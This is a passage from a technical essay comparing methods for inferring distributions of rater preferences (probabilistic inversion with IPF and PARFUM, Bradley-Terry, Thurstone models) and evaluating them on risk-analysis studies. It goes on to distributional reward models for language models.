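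One of Neslo's examples seems to have this problem. Commuters choose between a car and two bus lines. All of them are indifferent between the buses, 60% prefer the car to bus 1, and 80% prefer the car to bus 2. A consistent commuter who is indifferent between the buses must rank both the same way against the car, so the two shares would have to be equal. Neslo nevertheless treats the example as solvable, because the shares pass a relaxed version of Marschak's condition, and reports that IPF makes the car the first choice of 79.9%. IPF gives this result if it applies the 80% target last. PARFUM would give 70%, halfway between the two targets.

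Du and colleagues prove that PARFUM's updates shrink towards zero even when the targets conflict, and that if a solution exists, PARFUM can converge only to a solution. They don't prove that it always converges, and Neslo and Cooke refer to an unpublished proof from 2007. Convergence follows from a result in Csiszár's slides, which describe a rule for estimating the proportions in a mixture from its overall distribution. If the components are simulated raters who each answer one question picked at random, this rule is exactly PARFUM. Csiszár states that the rule converges from any positive starting weights, whether or not the targets conflict, and that it minimises the divergence of the fitted shares from the targets. PARFUM's weights therefore maximise the probability of the panel's votes, if we treat the votes as independent. This is maximum likelihood, the principle behind the usual Bradley-Terry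 fit, applied to a much more flexible model.

PARFUM converges more slowly than IPF. In a demonstration included with Cooke's program UNIBALANCE, a panel compares six policies, which gives 15 pair shares to match. IPF matched them to four decimal places after 100 rounds. PARFUM still had substantial errors after 1,000 rounds and needed 5,000 to do as well. The IPF solution also gave correlations that a Thurstone Case V model could not produce, such as 0.28 between the utilities of policies 2 and 6 and almost none between those of policies 1 and 2.

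The usual advice is to use IPF when the targets are compatible and PARFUM when they aren't, and according to Du and colleagues, they usually aren't. In a study of how bacteria spread along a chicken processing line, 50,000 simulated parameter sets couldn't reproduce the experts' judgements of six quantities, and drawing more sets didn't help. IPF always matched the judgements of the sixth quantity, because it adjusted for that one last, but it missed others. Du and colleagues report that PARFUM's results worsened more gradually, though they didn't measure this.

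### The car and the two buses

Another of Neslo's commuter examples has compatible shares and no ties, so it allows a fair comparison with Bradley-Terry. In it, 60% of commuters prefer the car to bus 1, 80% prefer the car to bus 2, and 55% prefer bus 1 to bus 2. If each pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry strengths are about 1 for the car, 0.526 for bus 1 and 0.343 for bus 2.

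| | Data | IPF | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car over bus 1 | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| Car over bus 2 | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Bus 1 over bus 2 | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Car is first choice | – | 53% | 54% |
| Bus 1 is first choice | – | 32% | 28% |
| Bus 2 is first choice | – | 14% | 18% |

Bradley-Terry misses every pair share by five to six percentage points. The observed odds are 1.5 to 1 for the car over bus 1 and 1.22 to 1 for bus 1 over bus 2, which under the model imply odds of 1.83 to 1 for the car over bus 2. The observed odds for that pair are 4 to 1, so the model cannot match all three pairs. The three errors are the same size because the model matches each item's total number of wins, so if it gives the car too many wins over bus 1, it must give the car too few over bus 2 by the same amount.

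The errors would matter to a bus company considering closing a line. IPF puts the two buses' combined share at 47%. If bus 1 closed, the company would keep only the 20% who prefer bus 2 to the car, a loss of 27 points. If bus 2 closed, it would keep the 40% who prefer bus 1 to the car, a loss of 7 points. Bradley-Terry also starts from about 47% but predicts losses of 21 and 12 points, which makes the loss from closing bus 2 look almost twice as large as it should.

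For first choices, however, there is no reason to trust IPF more than Bradley-Terry. Many populations fit the three pair shares. In these populations, the car could be the first choice of 40% to 60% of commuters, bus 1 of 20% to 40%, and bus 2 of 0% to 20%. Some of them have exactly the first-choice shares that Bradley-Terry predicts. IPF's shares of 53%, 32% and 14% come from the population closest to the uniform distribution it started from. A company that wanted to know commuters' first choices would do better to ask them directly.

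The two methods differ more when items are near-duplicates. Suppose the two bus lines are identical, commuters split evenly when comparing the car with either bus, and the survey records that everyone is indifferent between the buses. Neslo draws the simulated utilities from a grid of values so that exact ties occur, and IPF then makes the car the first choice of half the commuters. Bradley-Terry gives all three options the same score and predicts a third for each, so the company would appear to gain customers by splitting one bus line into two identical ones. IPF avoids this error only if the survey records ties. If people are forced to choose between the buses and half pick each one, IPF also predicts a third for each option.

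### What the starting sample contributes

IPF and PARFUM change the weights of simulated raters but not their utilities. A rater's weight depends on the rater's choices, which depend only on how the rater ranks the items. Two simulated raters with the same ranking therefore always have the same weight, even if one barely prefers the first item to the second and the other strongly prefers it. The data constrain how much weight each ranking gets, but the distances between items within a ranking come from the starting sample.

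With a uniform start, this leads to a simple formula. If n utilities are drawn uniformly and sorted, the one in kth place from the bottom has a mean of k/(n + 1). An item's place from the bottom is one more than the number of items it beats, and the average number it beats is the sum of its pair shares. So if the weights reproduce every pair share, the mean utility of item i is

$$\text{mean utility of } i = \frac{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} p(i,j)}{n + 1}$$

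For the car, this gives (1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.60, which matches Neslo's simulation. For bus 1 and bus 2 it gives 0.49 and 0.41, but Neslo's table has 0.463 and 0.439. Those are the values for a population where 45% prefer bus 1 to bus 2, so that comparison seems to have been reversed in that run.

The formula amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an item one point for each item a voter ranks below it. It can be computed directly from the pair shares, without 10,000 simulated raters. Reweighting is useful for estimating what the pair shares don't give directly, such as correlations and first choices, but these estimates also depend on the starting distribution wherever the data don't determine them.

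The starting distribution also determines the size of the gaps between mean utilities. If everyone prefers A to B, a uniform start gives means of 0.67 and 0.33, whether the raters find B slightly worse or dreadful. The choice of start can also change which item has the higher mean. Suppose an analyst knows the full rankings, and half the raters rank A above B above C while the other half rank them in reverse. A is divisive and B is everyone's second choice. With a uniform start, both have a mean of 0.50. If the analyst squares all the starting utilities, which keeps them between 0 and 1 and changes nobody's choices, A leads by 0.35 to 0.30. With square roots instead, B leads by 0.69 to 0.66. Du and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guidance on how to choose the starting distribution.

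The spread of the recovered utilities is also a poor measure of disagreement. With two items and a uniform start, each item's utility has a standard deviation of 0.29 when raters are evenly split and still 0.24 when 99% of them agree. Most of that spread comes from the starting sample and would remain even if the raters were unanimous. The weights on the different rankings, or simply the pair shares, are better measures of how much raters disagree.

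An analyst can add assumptions to narrow down the possible solutions, but even one that seems cautious, such as independence, can move the solution further from the uniform start than the data require. Neslo compares the IPF solution for two items with the closest solution in which the two utilities are independent. When 80% prefer one item, IPF gives means of 0.60 and 0.40 and a correlation of 0.14. Requiring independence pushes the means apart to 0.66 and 0.36 and raises the divergence from the uniform start from 0.19 to 0.31. For one set of three items, the divergence rises from 0.21 to 0.55.

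### Too many items for the sample

A uniform starting distribution spreads the simulated raters evenly over all possible rankings, but the number of rankings quickly becomes too large to cover as items are added. Six items have 720 rankings, so a sample of 10,000 raters has about 14 for each. Ten items have 3.6 million, so most rankings have no simulated rater. A ranking that is missing from the sample can't gain weight, however common it is in the panel.

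The method works worst when the panel agrees most, because few simulated raters then match the panel. If everyone ranks six policies in the same order, only about 14 of the 10,000 simulated raters match, and those 14 get all the weight. With ten policies, there would probably be no matches, and IPF would fail even though a single ranking fits the data perfectly. If opinions are widely scattered, most of the sample stays in use. An analyst should therefore report the effective sample size with the results, and rerun the procedure with a fresh sample to see whether the results change. Drawing the simulated raters from a fitted Thurstone model would make more of them resemble the panel, but the gaps between utilities would then come from Thurstone's assumptions.

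More items also mean more targets, especially when the data are rankings. Kurowicka and colleagues asked 11 experts to rank hypothetical animal diseases, in groups of seven diseases, by the threat they posed to people. For one group, the rankings gave 35 targets, each the share of experts who put a given disease in a given place. With 100,000 simulated experts, IPF matched all 35 to within about a percentage point.

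To fit five groups at once, they kept only the rank positions that at least three experts had given to the same disease, which left 53 targets for 27 diseases. Some of the fitted shares were then off by about 20 percentage points. This may be partly because each simulated expert had weights for nine disease attributes instead of a free utility for each disease, which makes some rankings impossible. The experts' own reversals probably hurt the fit too, since only one of the 11 ranked the repeated diseases consistently. A poor fit alone doesn't show whether the sample is too small, the model too rigid or the raters inconsistent. The easiest first check is to draw a larger sample.

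### A small panel's shares are not exact

Both algorithms try to match the observed shares exactly, however few raters produced them. The disease study had 11 experts, so each accounted for nine percentage points. If three of them put a disease in last place, the target was 27%, but that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from 6% to 61%. Keeping only the places with at least three votes removes the weakest evidence, but the algorithms still try to match the remaining shares as if they were certain.

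Unanimous votes are the worst case. If all 11 experts prefer A to B, the target for B is zero, so the first IPF update gives zero weight to every simulated expert who prefers B. Later updates only multiply the weights, so they can't bring these experts back. Yet even if 24% of the population preferred B, all 11 experts would prefer A by chance 5% of the time. Replacing 11–0 with 10.5–0.5, as some analysts do for Bradley-Terry, keeps some weight on the simulated experts who prefer B.

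A fuller remedy is to resample whole raters, as with Thurstone and Bradley-Terry scores, and repeat the inversion for each new panel. Some panels may have incompatible shares, so PARFUM is the safer algorithm. The formula above gives the uncertainty in the mean utilities without simulation. If Neslo's shares came from 20 commuters who each compared all three options, and IPF's mix of rankings is right, the car's mean utility would be 0.60 with a margin of error of 0.08.

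## Predicting items nobody compared, and testing the prediction

Reweighting simulated raters gives utilities only for the items a panel compared. In Neslo's study of health states, the raters ranked 17 states, but the classification used to define them can describe 729. Reward model developers have the same problem on a larger scale, since almost every answer a language model writes is new. To predict preferences for new items, an analyst can describe every item by the same few attributes and estimate how much raters care about each attribute.

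### Utility as a weighted sum of attributes

The standard model gives rater s the following utility for item i:

$$u_s(i) = \sum_j \omega_{s,j}\, c_{i,j}$$

Here c_{i,j} is the item's score on attribute j, which is the same for everyone, and ω_{s,j} is the weight that rater s puts on that attribute. The analyst draws random weights for a large number of simulated raters, works out how each of them would choose, and runs IPF or PARFUM as before. The result is a distribution over attribute weights. For two new items a and b, the predicted pair share is

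$$p(a,b) = \sum_s q_s\,\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_j \omega_{s,j}\,(c_{a,j}-c_{b,j})>0\Big]$$

where q_s is the share of the panel that simulated rater s stands for after reweighting, and the bracket counts 1 if the rater prefers a and 0 otherwise. An analyst who wants only a new item's mean utility can multiply its attribute scores by the mean weights.

The health study used six attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, anxiety or depression, and cognitive functioning. Each runs from 1 (no problems) to 3 (severe problems). The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a higher weighted total is worse. Two of the 17 states differ only in pain and usual activities. The first has extreme pain and no trouble with usual activities, while the second has moderate pain and some trouble. Under the model, a rater prefers the second state exactly when they give pain more weight than usual activities.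 Twelve of the 19 raters ranked the second state best in its group of five, so at least those twelve must put more weight on pain.

The model then has to predict the same split for every pair of states that trades one level of pain for one level of usual activities, whatever the other four attributes are. It also has to treat the step from no pain to moderate pain as exactly as bad as the step from moderate to extreme. These assumptions allow predictions for all 729 states from data on 17, but they could easily be wrong.

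Plain reweighting takes the distances between utilities from the starting sample, a weakness that attributes also help to address. Suppose only pain and usual activities matter. A rater who accepts one more level of trouble with usual activities to remove one level of pain must give pain a weight above 1/2. If the same rater refuses two more levels of trouble for the same relief, the weight must be below 2/3. With enough such choices, the data determine the distances, provided that utility is a weighted sum of the attribute levels.

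A reward model's output layer usually computes the same kind of sum. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and the last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. This lets the model score an answer that nobody has compared. An ordinary reward model has one set of weights for all raters, whereas inversion estimates a distribution of weights. The other big difference is that a risk analyst picks and names the attributes in advance, while a network learns its own. The network may learn an attribute that an analyst would have forgotten, but its numbers rarely have an obvious meaning, so nobody can say in advance which weights should be positive.

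### Why raters rank items instead of attributes

A weight means nothing without a unit, which makes it hard to ask raters directly how important each attribute is, even though that would be quicker. Kurowicka and colleagues point out that if an analyst measured a disease's speed of spread in weeks instead of days, its weight would have to change too, and a rater would have to keep all the units in mind to give sensible weights. Neslo adds that attributes overlap. Nobody can say how much "usual activities" matters without knowing how much of it "self-care" already covers.

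In *Prioritizing Emerging Zoonoses in The Netherlands*, Havelaar, van Rosse and colleagues (2010) asked 29 people to rank hypothetical diseases described by seven attributes, and also to rank the attributes directly. Zoonoses are diseases that pass from animals to humans. Transmission between humans came top in the direct ranking, but its weight inferred from the disease rankings was 0.34, about half that of the human fatality rate (0.64). The paper reports no significant correlation between the two sets of results (p = 0.29). This is only weak evidence of a conflict, because the published figures give a correlation of 0.46, and with only seven attributes it would have to exceed 0.75 to be significant.

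### Five levels of validation

Neslo complains that people who model utilities hardly ever test their models on data they didn't fit, and sets out five levels of validation:

1. The raters' answers are consistent with the model, without reversals or votes for dominated items.
2. Some distribution of utilities, with no attribute model, reproduces the panel's votes.
3. The attribute model reproduces the votes used to fit it.
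4. The attribute model, fitted to some of the votes, predicts the others.
5. The model predicts how new raters will judge new items.

If a panel's votes pass the second level and fail the third, the problem must lie in the attributes or the weighted sum. Only the fifth level tests the attribute model's purpose, which is to predict items nobody compared. The held-back votes in the fourth level usually come, in practice, from the same raters and concern the same items as the votes used to fit the model.

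Four risk-analysis studies put the model through some of these tests.

| Study | Raters | Items | Attributes | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal diseases (Kurowicka and colleagues) | 11 | 30 | 9 | Six overlapping groups of seven |
| Threats to coastal ecosystems (Neslo) | 64 | 30 | 5 | Five greatest and five least threats |
| Health states (Neslo) | 19 | 17 | 6 | Five overlapping groups of five |
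| Foods with nanomaterials (Neslo) | 21 | 26 | 10 | Five safest and five riskiest |

### How well the weights reproduce the votes

In the health study, R², the fraction of the variation in the observed shares that the fitted shares account for, was about 0.90 for all 19 raters and 0.96 for the 13 who never reversed themselves. Leaving out the other six would tend to raise R² however careful they were, because no utility function can reproduce a reversal. When Neslo dropped the attributes and let every state have its own utility, R² for the 13 was 0.999, so the weighted sum had lost little accuracy.

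A high R² on the votes used for fitting is also fairly weak evidence, because a distribution over six weights is very flexible. The published plots leave out positions that no rater chose, so they don't show how often the model predicts votes that nobody cast.

The other panels were harder to fit. In the coastal study, rising sea temperature got 34% of the first places, but the fitted model gave it 44%. No set of positive weights can put a dominated threat first, so the model redistributes the 22% of first places that went to such threats among the others, and 34% divided by the remaining 78% is 44%.

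When Kurowicka and colleagues combined five groups of diseases, they found misfits of about 20 percentage points, or a little over two of the 11 experts' votes. For the foods, even free utilities couldn't reproduce all the votes until Neslo left out every position that only one or two experts had chosen. That failure may be due more to the method than to the experts, since even a million simulated raters cover very few of the possible orders of 26 products.

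Kurowicka and colleagues had already dropped the sixth group of diseases, which contained the least severe ones, because a test couldn't distinguish its rankings from random orderings. Havelaar and colleagues dropped two of their five groups for the same reason. This is a strange choice when the aim is to measure disagreement, because rankings from opposed camps can look as random on this test as guesses do. Havelaar and colleagues did ask their panel to rank one group again two weeks later, and only 6% of the positions had moved by two or more places. But that was a group they kept, so the result doesn't show whether the panel disagreed or guessed in the two they dropped.

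### Weights that change with the items

A model can predict new items only if its weights also apply to them. In the animal-disease study, the weights varied considerably with the groups of diseases used to fit the model. When Kurowicka and colleagues fitted the second group alone, the mean weight was 0.61 for public risk perception and 0.59 for speed of spread between animals. When they fitted five groups together, these means were 0.20 and 0.22. They suggest that severe and mild diseases may need different models.

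Neslo found something similar in two studies. In the health study, pain was the most important attribute in most of the groups when they were fitted separately, but self-care came first when all the groups were fitted together. In the food study, solubility had a weight of 5% in the fit to the safest products and 10% in the fit to the riskiest, while particle size went from 12% to 8%. A rational expert could well have such preferences, since an attribute can matter more at one end of its range than at the other, but a weighted sum can't represent them. The model could include curved terms and interactions between attributes, and Neslo notes that inversion would still work, but each one adds a weight to estimate from the same small panel.

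Some of these shifts may be due to chance. None of the weights has a margin of error that accounts for the size of the panel, and with 11 to 21 raters those margins would be wide.

The estimated spread of utilities can be even less stable than the weights. When Neslo fitted the coastal model to the top four places, the utility of rising sea temperature had a standard deviation of 1.9 across simulated experts, compared with 4.1 when the fit used all ten places. An analyst who used the standard deviation to measure disagreement would find about twice as much with ten places as with four.

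### Predicting votes held back from the fit

Kurowicka and colleagues tested how few of the 35 targets from one group of diseases they needed. They fitted the model to four subsets and measured the error in the mean scores against the full fit, and the error in the shares against both the experts' votes and the full fit.

| Votes used | Targets | Error in mean scores | Error against votes | Error against full fit |
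|---|---|---|---|---|
| All places except the fourth | 30 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Two lowest and two highest places | 20 | 0.50 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| Lowest and highest places | 9 | 0.56 | 3.53 | 3.61 |
| Places with at least three votes | 10 | 0.54 | 1.63 | 1.69 |

The paper states that the ten-target version performed best on all three measures, but its figures show the 30-target version ahead on all three. The figures do indicate that ten targets, each based on several votes, work better than nine extreme ones, and better than 20 on two of the three measures. The size of the errors is hard to interpret because the paper defines the last two measures as root mean square differences between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, yet most of the reported values do.

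For the coastal threats, Neslo fitted the model to the first four places and predicted the fifth. The predictions correlated at about 0.60 with the votes across the 17 threats listed for fifth place. Some misses were large. For example, the model predicted that shipwrecks would get 23% of the fifth places, but they got 3%.

Neslo calls the predictions reasonably good but doesn't compare them with a simpler method, such as assuming that each threat gets the same share of fifth places as it got of fourth places. Across the same 17 threats, this simpler method is off by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the model, which uses five attributes and a distribution of weights, does about as well at 4.1. The simpler method's predictions correlate less with the votes (0.38) than the model's do.

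In the health study, the model predicted unpopular positions badly. Neslo and Cooke fitted it to the positions that more than 30% of the raters had chosen, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions were widely scattered. They looked much better after averaging, but averaging makes the test easier. Each state's shares must add up to 100%, so a model that fits the popular positions will have about the right total left over for the others.

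Even a perfect model might have failed this test, because shares from 13 raters are so imprecise that they would scatter around even correct predictions. Splitting the votes by popularity also adds a bias, because some positions are popular only by luck, and those all end up in the data used for fitting. A random split would avoid this bias.

Comparing two models on the same votes is more informative, since the same noise affects both. Neslo and Cooke found that free utilities predicted the held-back votes better than the attribute model did, both overall and for the unpopular positions. That suggests the raters cared about something the six attributes don't capture. But free utilities can't predict anything about the other 712 states, so they can't replace the attribute model. A fairer test would leave out all the votes on one state, fit the attribute model to the other 16, predict how raters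 would place the missing one, and repeat this for each state. This needs no new data, but none of the four studies reports trying it.

For the foods, Neslo tried three ways of splitting the votes. Fitting the positions that at least three experts had chosen gave a perfect fit but the worst predictions. Fitting the two thirds of positions with the fewest votes gave the worst fit but the best predictions. Neslo adopted the first split because of its perfect fit, which is a poor reason to choose a test of prediction. Choosing the split with the best predictions would have been no better, because an analyst has to choose the split before seeing any results.

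### Twelve new products

The food study is the only one of the four that tested new items on new raters. At a workshop in May 2010, three groups of experts invented food products, scored them on the ten attributes and recorded whether they considered each one safe. The model then scored the 12 products, and each group said whether the resulting order matched its own. The best version of the model put nine of the 12 in the right place. Weighting all ten attributes equally, which requires no preference data, put six in the right place.

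That result is encouraging, but it rests on very little evidence. If the count refers to places within each group's own ranking, a random order would get three right on average, one per group. Places in a ranking also aren't independent, because misplacing one product misplaces at least one other, so the gap between nine and six could come from a single group. Suppose the fitted model was right on every product that equal weights got right, plus three more. If each of those three was equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the fitted model by chance one time in eight.

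The comparison also favours the fitted model because nine is the best score from six versions. Neslo fitted the model to the safest products, the riskiest or both, each with and without the rarely chosen positions. Trying six versions made it more likely that one would score nine by chance. The experts also judged the match after the model had produced its order, which may have made them more willing to agree with it.

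The model is meant to screen new products, so the kind of error also matters. Neslo reports that the model sometimes marked safe products as unsafe but never the reverse. However, the scores were bunched together and didn't reflect how safe or unsafe the experts had meant the products to be. According to Neslo, this is because the experts designed the products with features in mind that the ten attributes leave out.

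Equal weights are also a weak baseline. A Bradley-Terry model can score new items just as easily if it makes each item's score a weighted sum of its attributes, with one set of weights for all raters. When inversion ranks new items by their mean utility, it also uses only one set of weights, the means. Counting correctly placed products therefore can't show that a distribution of weights is useful. To show that, an analyst would have to predict how raters split on new items and compare the predictions with those of the Bradley-Terry model.

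A stronger rival is mixed logit, a standard model in economics that gives each person their own weights and adds random noise to each choice. Neslo objects that it assumes how utilities are correlated, whereas inversion infers this from the data. But mixed logit can treat a rater's slip as noise, while inversion has to explain every slip as a difference in weights. At least in these studies, inversion also fits only the panel's shares, so it ignores which rankings came from the same person. Either method could predict better, and the four studies include no test of inversion against mixed logit or Bradley-Terry on the same held-back votes.

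### Scoring real diseases

Havelaar and colleagues took the mean weights from their panel's work on hypothetical diseases and used them to rank 86 real diseases that might emerge in the Netherlands. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores ran from 0.15 for Dhori virus to 0.68 for H5N1 bird flu. They describe the error bars on these scores as the valuations of a random stakeholder. But the calculation uses only mean weights, so the bars show uncertainty about the diseases and not disagreement on the panel. The scores therefore have the same problem that Neslo criticizes in the usual way of valuing health states, which reports one average and loses the variation between experts.

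The weights also mattered less than the scales, which the analyst chooses rather than the raters. Equal weights gave scores fairly similar to those from the panel's weights, although even small differences in score could change a disease's rank. Replacing the natural units with levels from 1 to 5, a common shortcut, changed the order more. Most diseases moved somewhere between five places in one direction and 15 in the other, and the largest move was 25 places.

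Brookes, Hernández-Jover and colleagues (2014), in *Building a picture*, kept the whole distribution. They ranked 30 diseases that could reach Australia's pig industry, using the preferences of 50 pig producers, 11.6% of those invited. They gave each disease fixed attribute scores, so the spread of its utility came only from differences between producers. They also split the producers into two groups before running the inversion. Blistering diseases such as foot-and-mouth ranked first for the 38 who cared most about livestock, while rabies ranked first for the 12 who cared most about human health. Averaging all 50 would have hidden this difference, which matters when deciding where to spend money on prevention.

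The smaller group had only 12 people from whom to estimate nine weights, so a strange weight or two is not surprising. Its mean weight for the share of pigs that fall ill was negative, so a disease that struck more pigs got a lower priority. It's hard to believe that pig producers want this. Requiring weights to be positive would have hidden the problem without adding any data.

Other researchers have estimated attribute weights without inversion. *Weighting of Criteria for Disease Prioritization Using Conjoint Analysis*, a Swiss study, had health professionals and students choose between sets of attributes, and used the mean results to score diseases. It cut 28 possible attributes to eight because the method requires them to be independent. In *Point of truth calibration for disease prioritisation*, Brookes, Barry and colleagues (2017) returned to the Australian pig producers and had them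 score the importance of each disease scenario instead of ranking several. Blistering diseases came first again, followed by swine fevers and then brain infections that people can catch from animals. The paper reports differences from the inversion results. The model that best matched the producers' judgements was fitted to all their responses together.

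## Building a distribution of rewards into a neural reward model

Probabilistic inversion needs a fixed list of items and, for each pair, the share of raters who prefer each item. Preference data for language models rarely provide either, because every prompt brings new answers and most pairs get only one vote. IPF would treat that vote as if all raters agreed. Starting from a uniform distribution, it would therefore give every such pair the same mean utilities, 0.67 for the winner and 0.33 for the loser. It would show no disagreement between raters and give no information about answers to new prompts.

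Describing items by attributes solved this problem for diseases and foods, but a neural network describes an answer with too many numbers for reweighting to work. Suppose it uses 4,096 numbers, and an analyst simulates 10,000 raters by giving those numbers random weights. Random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost at right angles. If the differences between answers are spread evenly over the space, the simulated rater most similar to a given real one will agree with that person on only about 52% of pairs, so reweighting the sample can't produce realistic raters.

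Training a network changes the utility functions themselves instead of reweighting a fixed sample of them. Each vote slightly adjusts weights that the network uses for every answer, so votes on one prompt affect predictions for similar answers to other prompts. This lets a network estimate the share of raters who prefer an answer even when each pair has only one vote. Suppose 100 pairs each have a long answer, a short answer and one vote, and 60 of the votes go to the long answer. A network that distinguishes the answers only by length will predict a 60% chance that a rater prefers the long answer in the next such pair. That is correct if 60% of raters prefer long answers. But the votes would look the same if all raters agreed and preferred the long answer on 60% of the prompts. Anything relevant that the network misses about a prompt can therefore look like disagreement between raters.

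### A mean and a spread for each answer

The simplest distributional reward model gives each answer a normal distribution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the network outputs a mean r(x,y) and a standard deviation s(x,y), and the predicted share is

$$p(y_1,y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s^2(x,y_1)+s^2(x,y_2)}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's model with unequal variances and no correlation (Case III), except that a network computes the means and variances instead of a table storing them for each item. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed it for language models and trained it to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer that won. The change to the network is small. In the version by Fang and colleagues, the usual output layer computes the mean and a second one computes the variance, which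 passes through a function that keeps it positive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues intended the spread to capture "hidden context", anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the network. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and a momentary lapse of attention. The spread therefore mixes disagreement with rater noise. It isn't meant to include estimation error, and it wouldn't disappear with unlimited data.

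Giving each answer its own spread lets a model fit patterns that Bradley-Terry rules out. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two shares imply 69% for the third. The normal model fits all three if A and C have the same standard deviation and B's is about 3.4 times as large.

The model does less well on the example from the first section, where a divisive answer B splits the raters evenly against both a plain answer A and a sloppy answer C, although 90% prefer A to C. With normal distributions, an even split requires equal means, so all three answers would need the same mean, and the model couldn't predict a preference for A over C. It can only approach the observed shares by making B's spread very large. At ten times the spread of the other two, it predicts 54% for A over B and 54% for B over C. More training would keep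 increasing the spread, so the fitted value would depend largely on when training stopped.

### Distributions with other shapes

The trouble with B is that its utilities fall into two clusters, and a normal distribution has only one peak. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a categorical version, in which the network gives each answer a probability for every value on an evenly spaced scale. If q₁(u) and q₂(v) are the probabilities that the two answers score u and v, the predicted share is

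$$p(y_1,y_2) = \sum_{u>v} q_1(u)\,q_2(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_u q_1(u)\,q_2(u)$$

The second sum counts ties as half a win. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, A always scores 3, B scores 1 or 5 with equal probability, and C scores 2 with probability 90% and 4 with probability 10%. These distributions reproduce the three shares exactly.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the same idea without adding an output layer. It prompts the language model to rate an answer and uses the model's probabilities for the possible ratings as the distribution. Its formula for the share leaves out the second sum, so a tie counts as a win for neither answer. When raters split evenly on a pair, the categorical loss is equally low whether both answers are certain to score 5 or both are spread over the whole scale. The ordinal loss is lowest when ties never happen, for example when one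 answer is fixed at 5 and the other is split between 1 and 9, even if every rater was indifferent. With either loss, an even split alone is not enough to determine whether an answer is divisive.

Diffusion reward models remove the fixed scale as well. Diffusion is the method behind many image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Wang and colleagues apply it to rewards. A frozen language model summarises the prompt and answer, and a small network learns to remove noise from a reward. During training, the developers take a known reward r₀, mix it with random normal noise ε, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture:

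$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \big(\hat\varepsilon(r_t, t, x, y) - \varepsilon\big)^2$$

The factor ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the step number t rises, so later steps contain more noise. To score a new answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which gives one possible reward. It does this 32 times, and the results approximate a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

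This works most naturally with ratings, because each rating supplies a value for r₀. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes and another on 273,000 pairs. The pairs have no ratings, so the team assigned artificial rewards of 0.5 to every winner and −0.5 to every loser, however much better the winner was. If the model were trained only to match these targets, a kind of answer that wins 70% of its comparisons would get 70% of its probability near 0.5 and 30% near −0.5. The network could represent a much richer distribution, but the targets contain only a win rate. An additional Bradley-Terry loss pushes the winner's reward above the loser's, but it also uses only the information about who won.

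### What pairs leave undetermined

Paired comparisons can't determine the reward scale of a model that learns its own variances. Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves the predicted shares unchanged. On their own, these changes are harmless because they affect only the zero point and unit of the reward scale.

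The problem is worse in practice because raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted share. One answer might have twice the standard deviation of an answer to another prompt because raters disagree more about it, or just because its prompt ended up with a larger scale in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a dataset with r², the fraction of the total variance in utility that comes from differences between the answers' means. This fraction changes if prompts are rescaled by different factors, though not if they are all rescaled by the same one.

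When a prompt has only two answers, the share of raters who prefer one of them isn't enough to determine two means and two standard deviations. A share of 70% fits a gap of 0.74 between the means if both standard deviations are 1. It fits a gap of 1.66 equally well if one standard deviation is 3 and the other is 1, and since either answer could have the larger one, the comparison can't show which answer is divisive. Thurstone's Case III needs at least four items, with all pairs compared, to estimate the means and standard deviations. A neural network can also use data on similar answers elsewhere, but the estimated variance then depends on which answers it treats as similar.

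Even if the network's outputs shared a common scale, comparisons couldn't always show which answer has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a poorer minority would benefit greatly from the information. If 80% of users are well off, an answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons with one that leaves it out. Multiplying the minority's benefit by ten wouldn't change any of those comparisons, but it could easily make including the information better on average. Their paper proves that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair. This applies to the mean in the normal model too,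 because the model must give the higher mean to whichever answer the majority prefers.

### Anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding judgements of single answers. Suppose raters also record whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the utilities at which an answer reaches these levels. If q₁ and q₂ are the fractions of raters who say that the answer reaches each level, the normal model implies

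$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1, \qquad z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$$

The two equations determine the two unknowns, the mean and standard deviation. With thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of raters call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Raters comparing the two answers directly would split evenly, which wouldn't show that the second is more divisive.

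Single answers rarely have enough labels for this calculation, so the network learns from all of them together. The training loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{pairs}} + \lambda\,\text{loss}_{\text{anchors}}$$

where the first part compares predicted and observed shares, the second measures how well the model predicts whether an answer falls below both thresholds, between them or above both, and λ sets the balance. Fang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the estimated means and variances approach the true ones as both kinds of data grow.

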